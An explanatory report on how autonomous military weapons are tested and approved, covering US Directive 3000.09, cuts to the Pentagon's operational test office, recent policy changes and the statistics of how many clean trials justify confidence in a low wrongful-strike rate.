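# Testing autonomous military systems: what evidence would justify trusting them

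## What autonomous military systems are and why they are hard to test

An autonomous military system is a machine, such as a drone, boat, ground vehicle or munition, that carries out a military task without continuous human control. Some carry only sensors or cargo. Others carry weapons, and a few of those can select and attack a target without further human action. Before relying on such a machine, commanders need evidence that it will behave as intended in the places and conditions where they plan to use it. Engineers have long-established methods for producing this evidence for aircraft, missiles and crewed vehicles, but autonomy undermines several of the assumptions behind those methods.

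Much of the public literature on testing autonomous military systems comes from the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the present administration calls the Department of War. People usually start from its definitions, even if they dislike them.

### Automatic, semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

An automatic system gives a fixed response to a fixed trigger. A land mine, for example, explodes when there is enough pressure on its fuse, and it cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer. The US Department of Defense's original directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), did not cover mines.

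A person selects the target for a semi-autonomous weapon, which then carries out some of the attack itself. The current US rules, Directive 3000.09, limit the term to weapons meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. One example is the Switchblade 600 from the US company AeroVironment, a loitering munition, which is a small flying weapon that can circle over an area before diving on a target. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a person flew earlier versions until the final dive, but they could keep pursuing a selected target if the data link failed.

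The same directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The 2023 revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it also defines an operator as a person. The Israeli Harpy, which detects and destroys enemy radar transmitters, arguably met this definition as early as the 1990s.

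A weapon's category depends on how people use it as well as on its design. Anduril, another US company, makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which can recognise and track targets by themselves. Its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack, so Just Security describes the drones as potentially autonomous weapons that are used semi-autonomously. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* gives the example of C-RAM, a defence against incoming rockets and mortar shells, which falls under different definitions depending on its operating mode.

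Even the word "select" is ambiguous. Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University and Oxford, asked in an article from the Future of Life Institute whether it means detecting a target or choosing one. A test team needs to know, because it can test detection by counting the objects the sensor picked up, but testing choice requires trials with several candidates in view, some of them forbidden. Other governments have also defined autonomy differently. In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence wrote of systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction", a standard the Harpy would fall well short of. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* criticises the phrase as close to a demand for general artificial intelligence.

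### Autonomy and artificial intelligence

Autonomy concerns who controls an action, while artificial intelligence (AI) is one way to build the controller. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for people who plan and run such tests, describes autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine and AI as a means of doing that task. A system can be autonomous using only hand-written rules, without machine learning (software that derives its behaviour from example data). Conversely, a program that sorts photographs for an analyst uses AI but takes no physical action.

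Many systems mix the two. In the guidebook's example of a driverless ground vehicle, a learned model might interpret the camera images, a rule-based planner might choose the route, and further software might combine their outputs into steering and braking. Testers can measure how often the camera model labels objects correctly, but for the complete vehicle they need to measure whether it completes its mission safely. Pentagon policy has not always distinguished the terms. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed to a 2021 memorandum that applied ethical principles to "AI-enabled autonomous systems", a phrase no policy had defined.

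### An example munition, and what trust in it means

Suppose an operator marks out an area and launches a loitering munition that searches it for armoured vehicles and may strike without further approval. Whether the munition counts as autonomous depends on how broad a "specific target group" may be. One of the directive's examples is a particular formation of enemy tanks, and Just Security suggests that "any armored vehicle" is probably too broad. On that reading, the munition is an autonomous weapon. If the operator instead sent it after one identified formation, it would look semi-autonomous, at least until the tanks scattered and it began to search for them one by one.

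Anyone who proposes to field this munition has to support three claims:

- It finds what it should. When armoured vehicles are in the area, it detects and attacks them.
- It does not strike what it should not, such as a tractor, an ambulance, a friendly vehicle or anything outside the boundary.
- It stops when told to. An order to abort ends the attack.

A single "accuracy" percentage supports none of them. In an invented example, recognition software marks 90% of armoured vehicles as targets and wrongly marks 1% of all other vehicles. Over a battlefield with 10 armoured vehicles and 100 others, it makes on average 9 correct marks and 1 wrong one. Over a road with 1 armoured vehicle and 1,000 others, the same software averages 0.9 correct marks and 10 wrong ones, so about 92% of its marks are errors. If engineers lower the confidence threshold for marking a target, the software will find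 more armoured vehicles but also wrongly mark more of the others. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold and a description of the traffic in the search area.

Abort orders travel by radio, which an opponent may jam, so the requirement about stopping must also specify what the munition does when no order can reach it.

Trust here means justified reliance on a system for a stated use, rather than a feeling. The Department of Defense guidebook distinguishes personal trust, which varies with experience and temperament, from trustworthiness, a property of the system that testers can measure more objectively. Trustworthiness depends first on effective performance, then on qualities such as safety, security, reliability, and the ability to report problems and remain under human control. Evidence of trustworthiness always applies to a particular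 use. Test results from open desert might justify relying on the munition there but not near a town.

Soldiers' reliance on a system can also differ from their belief in it. The Defense Science Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024), written by outside experts who advise the Secretary of Defense, describes soldiers who do not believe a system is trustworthy but use it without controls because they have no alternative, and others who believe in a system but will not let it run without controls. The board observed that the military usually handles both problems through training. Training is a reasonable way to reduce needless suspicion of a sound system, but it cannot provide evidence that a doubtful system works.

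### How armed forces test a weapon

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its written requirements, from validation, which checks that it does what its users need. A weapon can pass verification and still fail validation. To verify the example munition, testers might compare its detection rate at two kilometres in daylight with the figure in the contract. To validate it, they would have ordinary soldiers use it in rain against a unit that hides its vehicles under trees.

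The Pentagon divides its tests in the same way. Developmental testing checks the system and its components against their specifications while engineers are still building it, so it largely corresponds to verification. Operational testing corresponds to validation. US law defines it as a field test under realistic conditions to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users".

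Different organisations run developmental and operational tests. Contractors run their own tests during development. The military services' test centres then run developmental tests, working closely with the programme buying the system. These tests come under an office that, as of August 2024, reported to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. Each service also has an independent organisation for operational tests. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office), which dates from 1983, oversees those organisations and publishes an annual report on the Pentagon's operational tests. In 2023 about 270 programmes were on the Pentagon's joint list for oversight of testing.

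Planners usually start with a concept of how the weapon will fight, derive system requirements from it, and then set detailed requirements for each part. Builders make the parts, and testers check the parts first, then the subsystems, then the whole weapon. The Defense Science Board credits this method with a good record on complicated systems. It works best when the requirements are complete, the design does not change, and conditions at the time of the test resemble those the planners expected.

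### Why the usual method fits autonomy badly

The Department of Defense guidebook lists two overarching difficulties. Testing has to become continuous rather than staged, and testers have to examine the machine's whole cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The guidebook also lists thirteen specific difficulties: requirements, test infrastructure, personnel, exploitable vulnerabilities, safety, ethics, data, teamwork between people and machines, opaque components, changing missions, learning in service, test coverage, and integration with other systems. Some of these are shortages that money could ease. Test ranges lack suitable tools, military testers often have no training in autonomy, and autonomy specialists have no training in military testing. Other difficulties make test results a less reliable guide to how a system will behave in the field.

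Autonomous military systems are hard to test largely because they have no operator to handle situations the engineers did not foresee. A pilot who sees that a supposed military column is full of refugees can break off the attack, even if no one planned for that case. Without a pilot, responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester, as the guidebook acknowledges. They have to show that hazards are absent, which is far harder than showing that one exists. For instance, one successful flight is enough to show that the example munition can hit a tank, but not that it will spare every ambulance.

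Operators also find new uses for old weapons. Engineers designed the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for static targets such as buildings, but aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. When a commander wants an autonomous weapon to do something new, testers will probably have to show that it can. Small faults can also grow more easily in an autonomous system. A noisy sensor or a short delay can distort every later step of the decision cycle, so the whole system may fail even if each component passed its own test.

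Testers then need requirements to test against, and written requirements for behaviour are often poor. The guidebook gives the example of a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything else. Engineers who lack experience of autonomy may write contradictory requirements, such as that the arm shall not contact objects and that it shall grasp the tool. They may list the objects to avoid, but the list will be incomplete. Or they may remove the detailed behaviour as untestable and leave only a broad goal. Engineers could make the same mistakes with the example munition. "Attack armoured vehicles" does not specify what to do about a burnt-out tank, a captured one or an armoured ambulance. A soldier would fill such gaps from common knowledge, but the designer of an autonomous weapon has to make every assumption explicit before anyone knows what situations will arise. Ethical requirements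 are even less precise, and there are no established standards for testing against the Pentagon's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable).

Learned components are also hard to test because a result in one situation may reveal little about another. With a falling bomb, an analyst can use physics to estimate what happens between two tested altitudes, but a learned image recogniser may have no comparable model. The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that brakes for stop signs because it has learned to react to a certain shade of red. It would pass any test in which only stop signs were red. Testers cannot cover every situation, because weather, terrain, background clutter, friendly forces and enemy action could produce billions or trillions of combinations by the Pentagon's estimate. Fifteen factors with four settings each already give more than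 a billion. Data are also limited, since real examples of enemy equipment in combat are scarce and vendors may withhold their own data as proprietary.

Software also changes after the test. Traditional US procurement assumes that a system will not change once in service, but developers of autonomous systems may issue updates weekly or even daily. Independent testers then have to report quickly without lowering the quality of their conclusions. Testing is harder still if the system keeps learning in the field, because a test shows only how it behaved at the time. In another of the guidebook's examples, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which might be sensible in a forest but disastrous on bare earth.

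How much this matters depends on the pace of change. The Defense Science Board judged existing test methods "generally adequate" for software that recognises major combat vehicles, since the vehicles and sensors change slowly and testers can measure identification rates and false alarms. That is encouraging for the part of the example munition that recognises targets, but it does not cover a weapon that acts on the recognition by itself. The board noted that devices that counter improvised bombs may need new versions within days or hours. Electronic warfare systems may have to adapt faster than a person can react.

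The last difficulty is that opponents adapt deliberately. Years can pass between setting requirements and the final operational tests, and enemy capabilities advance in the meantime, so a weapon may meet its specification and still be unsuited to the war it is used in. Adversaries also conceal their plans and tactics and plant misleading information about them, so testers have to guess at the behaviour they most need to reproduce. Small, deliberate changes to a sensor's input can fool a learned component, and an enemy, unlike the weather, will exploit that weakness once they find it. If they discover that a painted pattern hides a tank, they will paint it on every tank, and a failure that was rare on the test range will become common in combat.

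## The rules for fielding and the offices that check the evidence

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, already requires developers to test autonomous weapons against an enemy who adapts. It lists the kinds of testing a weapon must go through and the officials who must approve it, but it does not state how good the results have to be, so a great deal depends on who judges them. Since May 2025 the Pentagon has removed most of the civilian posts in its independent operational test office.

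### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or unarmed systems, even fully autonomous ones such as cargo drones or scout boats.

Developers must put each covered weapon through rigorous verification and validation and realistic developmental and operational tests. This work, together with training and tactics, must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon functions as anticipated against adversaries who use realistic countermeasures. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator before continuing. It must be robust enough to keep the probability and consequences of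 failure low.

Each of these requirements suggests particular trials for the example munition. Testers could park an armoured vehicle fifty metres outside the search area and see whether the munition attacks it. They could let the permitted time run out while the munition is diving. To represent the adaptive adversary, they would need a unit that has watched the munition fly and is free to hide, scatter or set out decoys.

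The directive also requires testers to analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour, run repeated cyber tests, and check that any AI is robust enough to meet its design requirements. They must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the autonomy software using new data. Changes made after the main operational test require further testing. These requirements apply whichever purchasing route a programme takes and whether or not the Pentagon's central offices oversee its tests. They also apply to prototypes once troops have them for operational use, because the directive then counts them as fielded.

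Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, first before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first review and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. In the first review they look at the design and the test plans. Before fielding they must verify, among other things, that:

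- testers have assessed the weapon's performance and reliability under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action;
- engineers have shown that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour;
- trained operators can understand its controls and can switch its functions on and off;
- someone is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, input data or use that could cause failures;
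- lawyers have completed their review.

None of the three officials who sign before fielding runs a test organisation. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who oversees developmental testing, is no longer on the panel at that stage. The operational test office has a seat only on the working group that supports the panel. The signatories therefore rely on others to interpret the test results.

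Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are supervised autonomous weapons that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle by shooting down incoming objects in a sudden or massed attack. The 2023 directive extends the exemption to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel targets. Weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets are also exempt. The example munition fits none of these categories, so it would need both approvals. A later version would need them again if its software, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differed substantially. Moving it from open desert to the edge of a town would probably count as a substantial difference.

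In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The waiver covers the review and its checklist, but the separate section on testing still applies. The public does not know how often the Pentagon conducts the review or waives it. Human Rights Watch noted in 2023 that, according to a 2019 congressional report, no weapon was known to have gone through senior review.

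### "Sufficient confidence" has no number

The directive sets no maximum rate of wrong strikes, minimum number of trials or required level of statistical confidence. It directs the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons.

The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It adds that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking, but it does not define "acceptable". Suppose the example munition hits the wrong vehicle once in 60 trial sorties. One reviewer might find that acceptable over an empty desert, another might reject it anywhere, and both could defend their decisions from the text.

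There is a decent reason not to set one number for every weapon. A gun that shoots down missiles over open sea and a munition that seeks out vehicles near villages carry different risks, so the directive calls for testing in proportion to the harm an unintended engagement could do. Officials could still set a number for each weapon before its trials begin, which would stop them from deciding afterwards that whatever the trials produced was good enough.

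The 2023 revision also loosened the wording. The original, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), already called for rigorous verification and realistic tests. Paul Scharre (2023) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compared the two versions line by line and found that these measures once had to "ensure" the results and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" in them. He called this a softer requirement, and it is, but testers can meet it, whereas no finite series of tests could ensure how a weapon would behave. The new wording's weakness is that officials need not publish how much confidence they had or why they thought it sufficient.

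More detailed standards are supposed to come from below. The directive makes the operational test office responsible for standards for realistic operational tests and for collecting data after fielding. In December 2024 the Pentagon published a manual, DoDM 5000.101, on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. (Live-fire tests examine how well a system survives enemy weapons and how much damage its own weapons do.)

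### The overdue update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the military and intelligence agencies. It gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. Officials were still revising the text in September, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that relays Washington Post reporting. By early December no updated directive appeared to be public. The 2023 version is therefore still the best guide to what the Pentagon requires, and outsiders can't yet tell what the new one will require of testers.

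The memorandum tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also to test AI systems rigorously and ensure they are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Its definition of robustness is demanding because it includes maintaining a level of performance outside the intended operating conditions. Testers normally try a weapon within its operating envelope, the stated range of places, conditions, targets and opponents in which it is meant to work. Under the memorandum's definition, they would also have to find out what a munition built for dry, open country does in snow or over a town. The memorandum defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is hard to demonstrate for a weapon whose radio link the enemy may jam.

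Another clause helps keep test results valid by requiring agencies to make sure that no company can materially modify an AI system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Otherwise, a vendor could replace the software that testers examined, and the test results would be for a version no longer in use.

The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI, due for internal review by 3 October, and a test range for AI if Congress funds it. Agencies are to publish the methods only "where appropriate". The wording of the directive's definitions, which determine which weapons go before the senior panel, is also unsettled. Just Security argued in July 2026 that it needs updating but not an overhaul.

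### British and international rules

The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies to military AI whether or not it is part of a weapon. The American directive covers weapons, including those without AI. A munition that attacked according to hand-written rules would therefore come under the directive but perhaps not under JSP 936. The reverse would be true of software that sorts intelligence photographs.

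Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain is a party to the protocol and the United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 still requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a complete one before fielding.

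Article 36 does not prescribe tests or oblige a state to publish its conclusion, but lawyers need test results to review a weapon properly. To decide whether commanders could lawfully use the example munition near a town, they would have to know how often it mistakes a tractor or a bus for an armoured vehicle in that kind of place. Because the article refers to "some or all circumstances", a review can also end in conditions, such as permission to use the weapon only where there is no civilian traffic, and those conditions are sound only if the trials behind them are.

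In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked lawyers to finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the required information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That may be plenty of time when a full set of trial results arrives with the request, but it leaves little time to ask for more if the results are thin.

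The United Nations talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons might have produced a common rule on how autonomous weapons must perform. Hundreds of diplomats met there in early September 2026 to negotiate a draft. Adevărul reported that on the last day the United States and Russia pressed for changes behind closed doors for about 15 hours, and several provisions were removed. One would have required the weapons to function predictably and safely. Another would have required a person to check AI-identified targets before an attack, and a third dealt with ethical considerations.

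The clause on predictability mattered most for testing. A government that has promised that its systems will behave predictably can be asked how it knows, and it needs some kind of trial to answer. With the clause removed, the draft as reported gave states little reason to test in any particular way. The draft was headed to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

### The operational test office after the cuts

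There is no fixed threshold at home or abroad, so the quality of the evidence depends on the people who examine it. Congress created the operational test office after scandals over weapons with serious faults that had reached troops or nearly did. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to reduce its staff and drop any function that was redundant or not required by law. He expected this to save $300 million a year.

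*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results of the order. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross quoted the GAO's slides in a letter of 12 August (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). According to the slides, the order cut the testing office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, and the number later recovered to 45. Other counts, including those in Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), measure different things.

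| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 126, then 30 | Authorised civilian posts before and after the order, filled or vacant | GAO's slides, quoted by the Office of Senator Warren |
| 106 | Civilian posts that were filled at the time of the order | Breaking Defense |
| 89, then 30 | Sum of the posts in GAO's table by area of work, May and June 2025 | GAO |
| 45 | Authorised civilian posts after the partial recovery | GAO (January 2026); Military Times dates it to September 2025 |
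| About 74% | Reduction in staff, with no starting number given | Office of Senator Warren |

The difference between 126 and 89 may come from two directorates that Hegseth's reorganisation abolished and that have no separate rows in the table. One handled emerging technologies, policy and strategic initiatives. GAO's figures all exclude military staff.

Staffing has recovered unevenly. By January 2026 the cyber programme had 9 of its former 10 posts, but the area for land and expeditionary warfare, which would probably oversee a weapon like the example munition, had 5 of its former 19. Military Times also reported gaps in expertise on electronic warfare. These gaps matter a good deal for autonomous weapons, because an enemy who jams a data link or feeds false signals to a sensor attacks the functions the machine has taken over from a person.

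The reorganisation also ended support from contractors at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that manages the Pentagon's raw test data. The remaining staff had no access to those data for about two months, and they lost secure rooms for classified work. Lower-ranking officials took over the duties of the office's deputy directors, who had held senior civilian rank, roughly equal to a two-star general. These officials will presumably find it harder to tell a general that a favoured programme needs another trial.

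The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell as well, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 for the four years before that. GAO's table shows that 173 programmes remained after some 90 were removed, although Breaking Defense described 173 as the number before the removals. The drop somewhat overstates the loss of scrutiny, since some programmes had completed their testing, merged or been cancelled. The office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, there are now nearly four programmes for each authorised civilian post, compared with about two before the cuts.

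Oversight is weakest in the Pentagon's fastest purchasing route, the "middle tier of acquisition", which lets the services prototype and field equipment by skipping steps of the usual process. As of February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on the oversight list, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of them. The law does not name these programmes among those the office must oversee. According to GAO, the office's staff worry that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

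If the army bought the example munition through the middle tier, Directive 3000.09 would still require realistic tests. Under the directive, however, the operational test office evaluates the evidence only for weapons it oversees, and approves test plans only for major programmes and others designated for oversight. If the munition were not on the oversight list, the army would run the trials and its own testers would judge them. The senior panel would then decide without the office's independent evaluation.

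The office's staff told GAO that the cuts raise the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls, but they identified no case where this had happened. They may have been biased, since the cuts were to their own office, and GAO acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes. Still, the absence of known cases after a single year is weak reassurance, because a shortfall that nobody documented would not appear in the records. Congress had asked the Pentagon for its own account of how the reorganisation affected testing, but by May 2026 the deadline had passed and the Pentagon had not delivered it.

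### The withdrawn test reports

For decades the public could read unclassified versions of the operational test office's annual reports to Congress. By 31 July 2026 the office had removed all of them from its public website. Military Times reported that readers now need a Pentagon-issued identity card to open them. A defence official told Federal News Network, a news outlet for government employees, that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports.

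Warren and Norcross objected that the law requires an unclassified version, with no restrictions on its distribution, whenever the office's report is classified or controlled. They thought the removal looked like an attempt to withhold information the public needs to judge whether expensive weapons work. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, which monitors federal spending, said Congress now has much less information for deciding what to buy.

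The official reason has some merit, because facts that are harmless individually can be revealing when combined, and AI tools make them easier to combine. But it supports editing future reports more than withdrawing old ones. Foreign intelligence services have had years to download the old reports, so removing them mostly affects researchers, journalists and voters who did not keep copies. The loss is serious for anyone trying to assess autonomous weapons from outside, because few other official accounts describe how a weapon behaved when ordinary troops used it under realistic conditions.

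### Waivers, Project Agincourt and a new command

Much of the Pentagon's testing regime rests on its own policy, which it can change or set aside without Congress. Its January 2026 AI strategy, which aims to make it an "AI-first" force, created a board that can waive test requirements not set by statute. The board cannot waive operational and live-fire testing of major programmes, because Congress has written that testing into law. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board appears able to waive its testing rules, even though the directive has its own, narrower waiver procedure.

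Memos are even weaker. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's October 2026 survey of ten AI projects, said the Pentagon's 2021 memo on responsible AI was "not a department instruction", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

Hegseth's September memo on counter-drone weapons relaxes the process in a more targeted way. One service may not repeat a safety review that another has done for the same system and use, unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials must use existing test results to speed up approvals for commanders who face the same threat, and must grant interim approvals where testing indicates low or manageable risk. This makes sense where the configuration and conditions are the same. But "the same use" is hard to establish for autonomous systems, because a recogniser that works over one coastline may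 fail over another for reasons that don't appear in the paperwork.

A larger change began on 30 September 2026, when Hegseth created Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. Owen West, a Marine Corps veteran and former energy trader, leads the project with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who has developed uncrewed systems. The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) that the project's immediate tasks include recommending where the services should put their money for autonomous systems and trying out a purchasing process built on rapid testing and fielding. The firm expects the project's leaders to influence testing priorities across the services well before the command exists.

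West and Strasiser set out their plan for evidence in a letter of 19 October, which MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reported. Companies will work directly with military units, and "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity and which it drops. West and Strasiser promised not to declare systems ready "on paper". Their letter gives no start date for operational testing.

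It is unclear how much of this needs new law. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers think that the president can create the command under existing powers if he notifies Congress, but that its intended budget and purchasing powers may require legislation. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the command itself must be authorised by statute. The memo she obtained, dated 30 November, set a 31 December deadline for consulting Congress about "service-like" authorities. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not legislate.

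A Senate committee approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). One Senate proposal would give a robotics command its own operational test authority. Each service already has an operational test organisation, so the proposal has precedent. The important questions are whether the command's testers would answer to the commander who wants the robots, and whether the central office would have enough staff to check their work.

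The politics may also shift. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported that Democrats won both houses in the November elections. Senator Jack Reed, who called the cuts to the operational test office "reckless and damaging" when Hegseth announced them, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee from January 2027.

### Testers close to users and testers independent of them

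People who want testers close to the troops have a good case. When developers change software every week, a test report that takes a year describes a version no longer in use. A unit that flies a drone every day can report a fault by the evening and try the repair a few days later. Soldiers also know things a distant test planner does not, such as where the enemy puts his jammers. Commanders in the Pacific and in Europe may need different equipment. Hegseth has said that the Pentagon means "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", arguing that people also die when weapons arrive late.

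In December 2025, six months before criticising the cuts, GAO urged the Pentagon to involve testers early in programmes, test in repeated short rounds and keep collecting users' views. It made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon agreed fully with seven and partly with five. According to Warren and Norcross, the Pentagon had carried out none of the recommendations by August 2026.

The case for independent testing rests on failures that occurred without it. Warren and Norcross cite the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed its tests. Congress made the office responsible for live-fire testing in 1986, after army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle. The people who order, build and buy a weapon usually want it to succeed, and even honest people can distort a test by choosing an easier range or leaving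 out a trial they expect to go badly.

Competitions do not remove the problem. A contest between two munitions can show which one hits more tanks, but the winner may still be unacceptable. The contest won't show how often either one strikes ambulances unless someone puts ambulances on the range and counts the hits, and a company or unit trying to win has little reason to ask for that. Combat evidence has a similar bias, because a crew usually finds out whether its munition destroyed the tank in front of it, but much less often whether another one hit a farmer's truck ten kilometres away. It also arrives only after the weapon is in use, too late to inform the decision to field it.

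Testers can still be independent if they live with a unit, watch every flight and share data with the developer the same day, provided that someone outside the programme writes their performance reviews and the programme cannot suppress their findings. This arrangement would suit autonomous weapons better than a remote test agency or a unit evaluating its own work. However, it requires many testers, because each stays with a single unit, and the central office's land warfare area has five civilian posts.

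## How many tests are enough

Directive 3000.09 does not define "sufficient confidence", but anyone with the trial results can use a short calculation to find the highest failure rate consistent with them. Showing that a failure is rare takes thousands of trials. The examples here mostly concern the second claim about the example munition, that it does not strike what it should not, because a force would want such strikes to be very rare.

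### What a run of clean trials shows

Let p be the chance that the munition makes a wrongful strike on any one sortie. The chance of a clean sortie is then 1 − p, and the chance of n clean sorties in a row is (1 − p)^n. Suppose testers fly n sorties and all are clean. They then ask how large p could be without making that result very surprising. By convention they draw the line at 5% and solve

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

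If a system has the same probability p of failing each of n independent tests and passes them all, the 95% upper limit on p is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Any larger p would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the limit is roughly 3/n.

Thirty sorties without a wrongful strike give an upper limit of 9.5% on the rate of wrongful strikes. That rules out a rate of one in ten, but a munition with a true rate of 5% would still get through 30 sorties cleanly about 21% of the time. One wrongful strike in 60 sorties is an observed rate of 1.7%, but the upper limit is 7.7%.

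| Wrongful-strike rate to rule out, per sortie | Sorties needed with no wrongful strike | Sorties needed with one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

A weapon also has to be much better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. If the munition's true failure rate were 1 in 2,000, half the 1 in 1,000 allowed, it would complete 2,995 sorties without a failure only about 22% of the time. At 1 in 10,000, it would do so about 74% of the time. Planners can allow a failure or two to avoid rejecting good weapons, but they then need more sorties.

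The unit used to count trials matters too. If the munition passes 100 civilian vehicles on each sortie and would attack one in every 1,000, it would make a wrongful strike on nearly one sortie in ten. A vendor could fly 30 sorties, count 3,000 vehicles passed without an attack, and claim to have met the 2,995 in the table. The claim would be wrong because the 3,000 passes are not separate trials.

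### Where the assumptions break

The formula holds only if the trials are independent, their mix of situations matches real use, and the software stays the same throughout. All three conditions usually fail to some degree.

Runs on the same morning over the same valley share the light, the ground and the kinds of vehicle present, so their results tend to agree. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with a formula that also gives a fair approximation here. If testers make n runs in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between two results in the same group, the runs carry about as much information as

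n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A ρ of 0 means that one result in a group reveals nothing about the others, and a ρ of 1 means that all of them come out the same way. Take 600 runs in 20 conditions, 30 runs in each, with ρ = 0.3. The divisor is 9.7, so the 600 runs are worth about 62. If all of them were clean, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 4.7%, whereas 600 independent runs would have given 0.5%.

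More runs in the same 20 conditions would barely help, since even an unlimited number would be worth only about 67 independent runs. Spreading the 600 runs over 200 conditions, three in each, would make them worth 375 independent runs. With the same ρ, the vendor's 3,000 vehicles are worth about 98 independent ones. Testers rarely know ρ in advance, so they should report the result for several plausible values. Software assessors have the same difficulty with driverless cars. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, treat successive decisions by a car's safety monitor as independent, but call this an approximation at best.

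The second condition is that the trials resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. Choosing which operating conditions to include in the trials is therefore a problem in itself.

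Software changes break the third condition. When engineers correct a fault, they may introduce a new one, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a correction except by running the new version for a long time without trouble. Taken strictly, this means each weekly update resets the count of clean sorties to zero.

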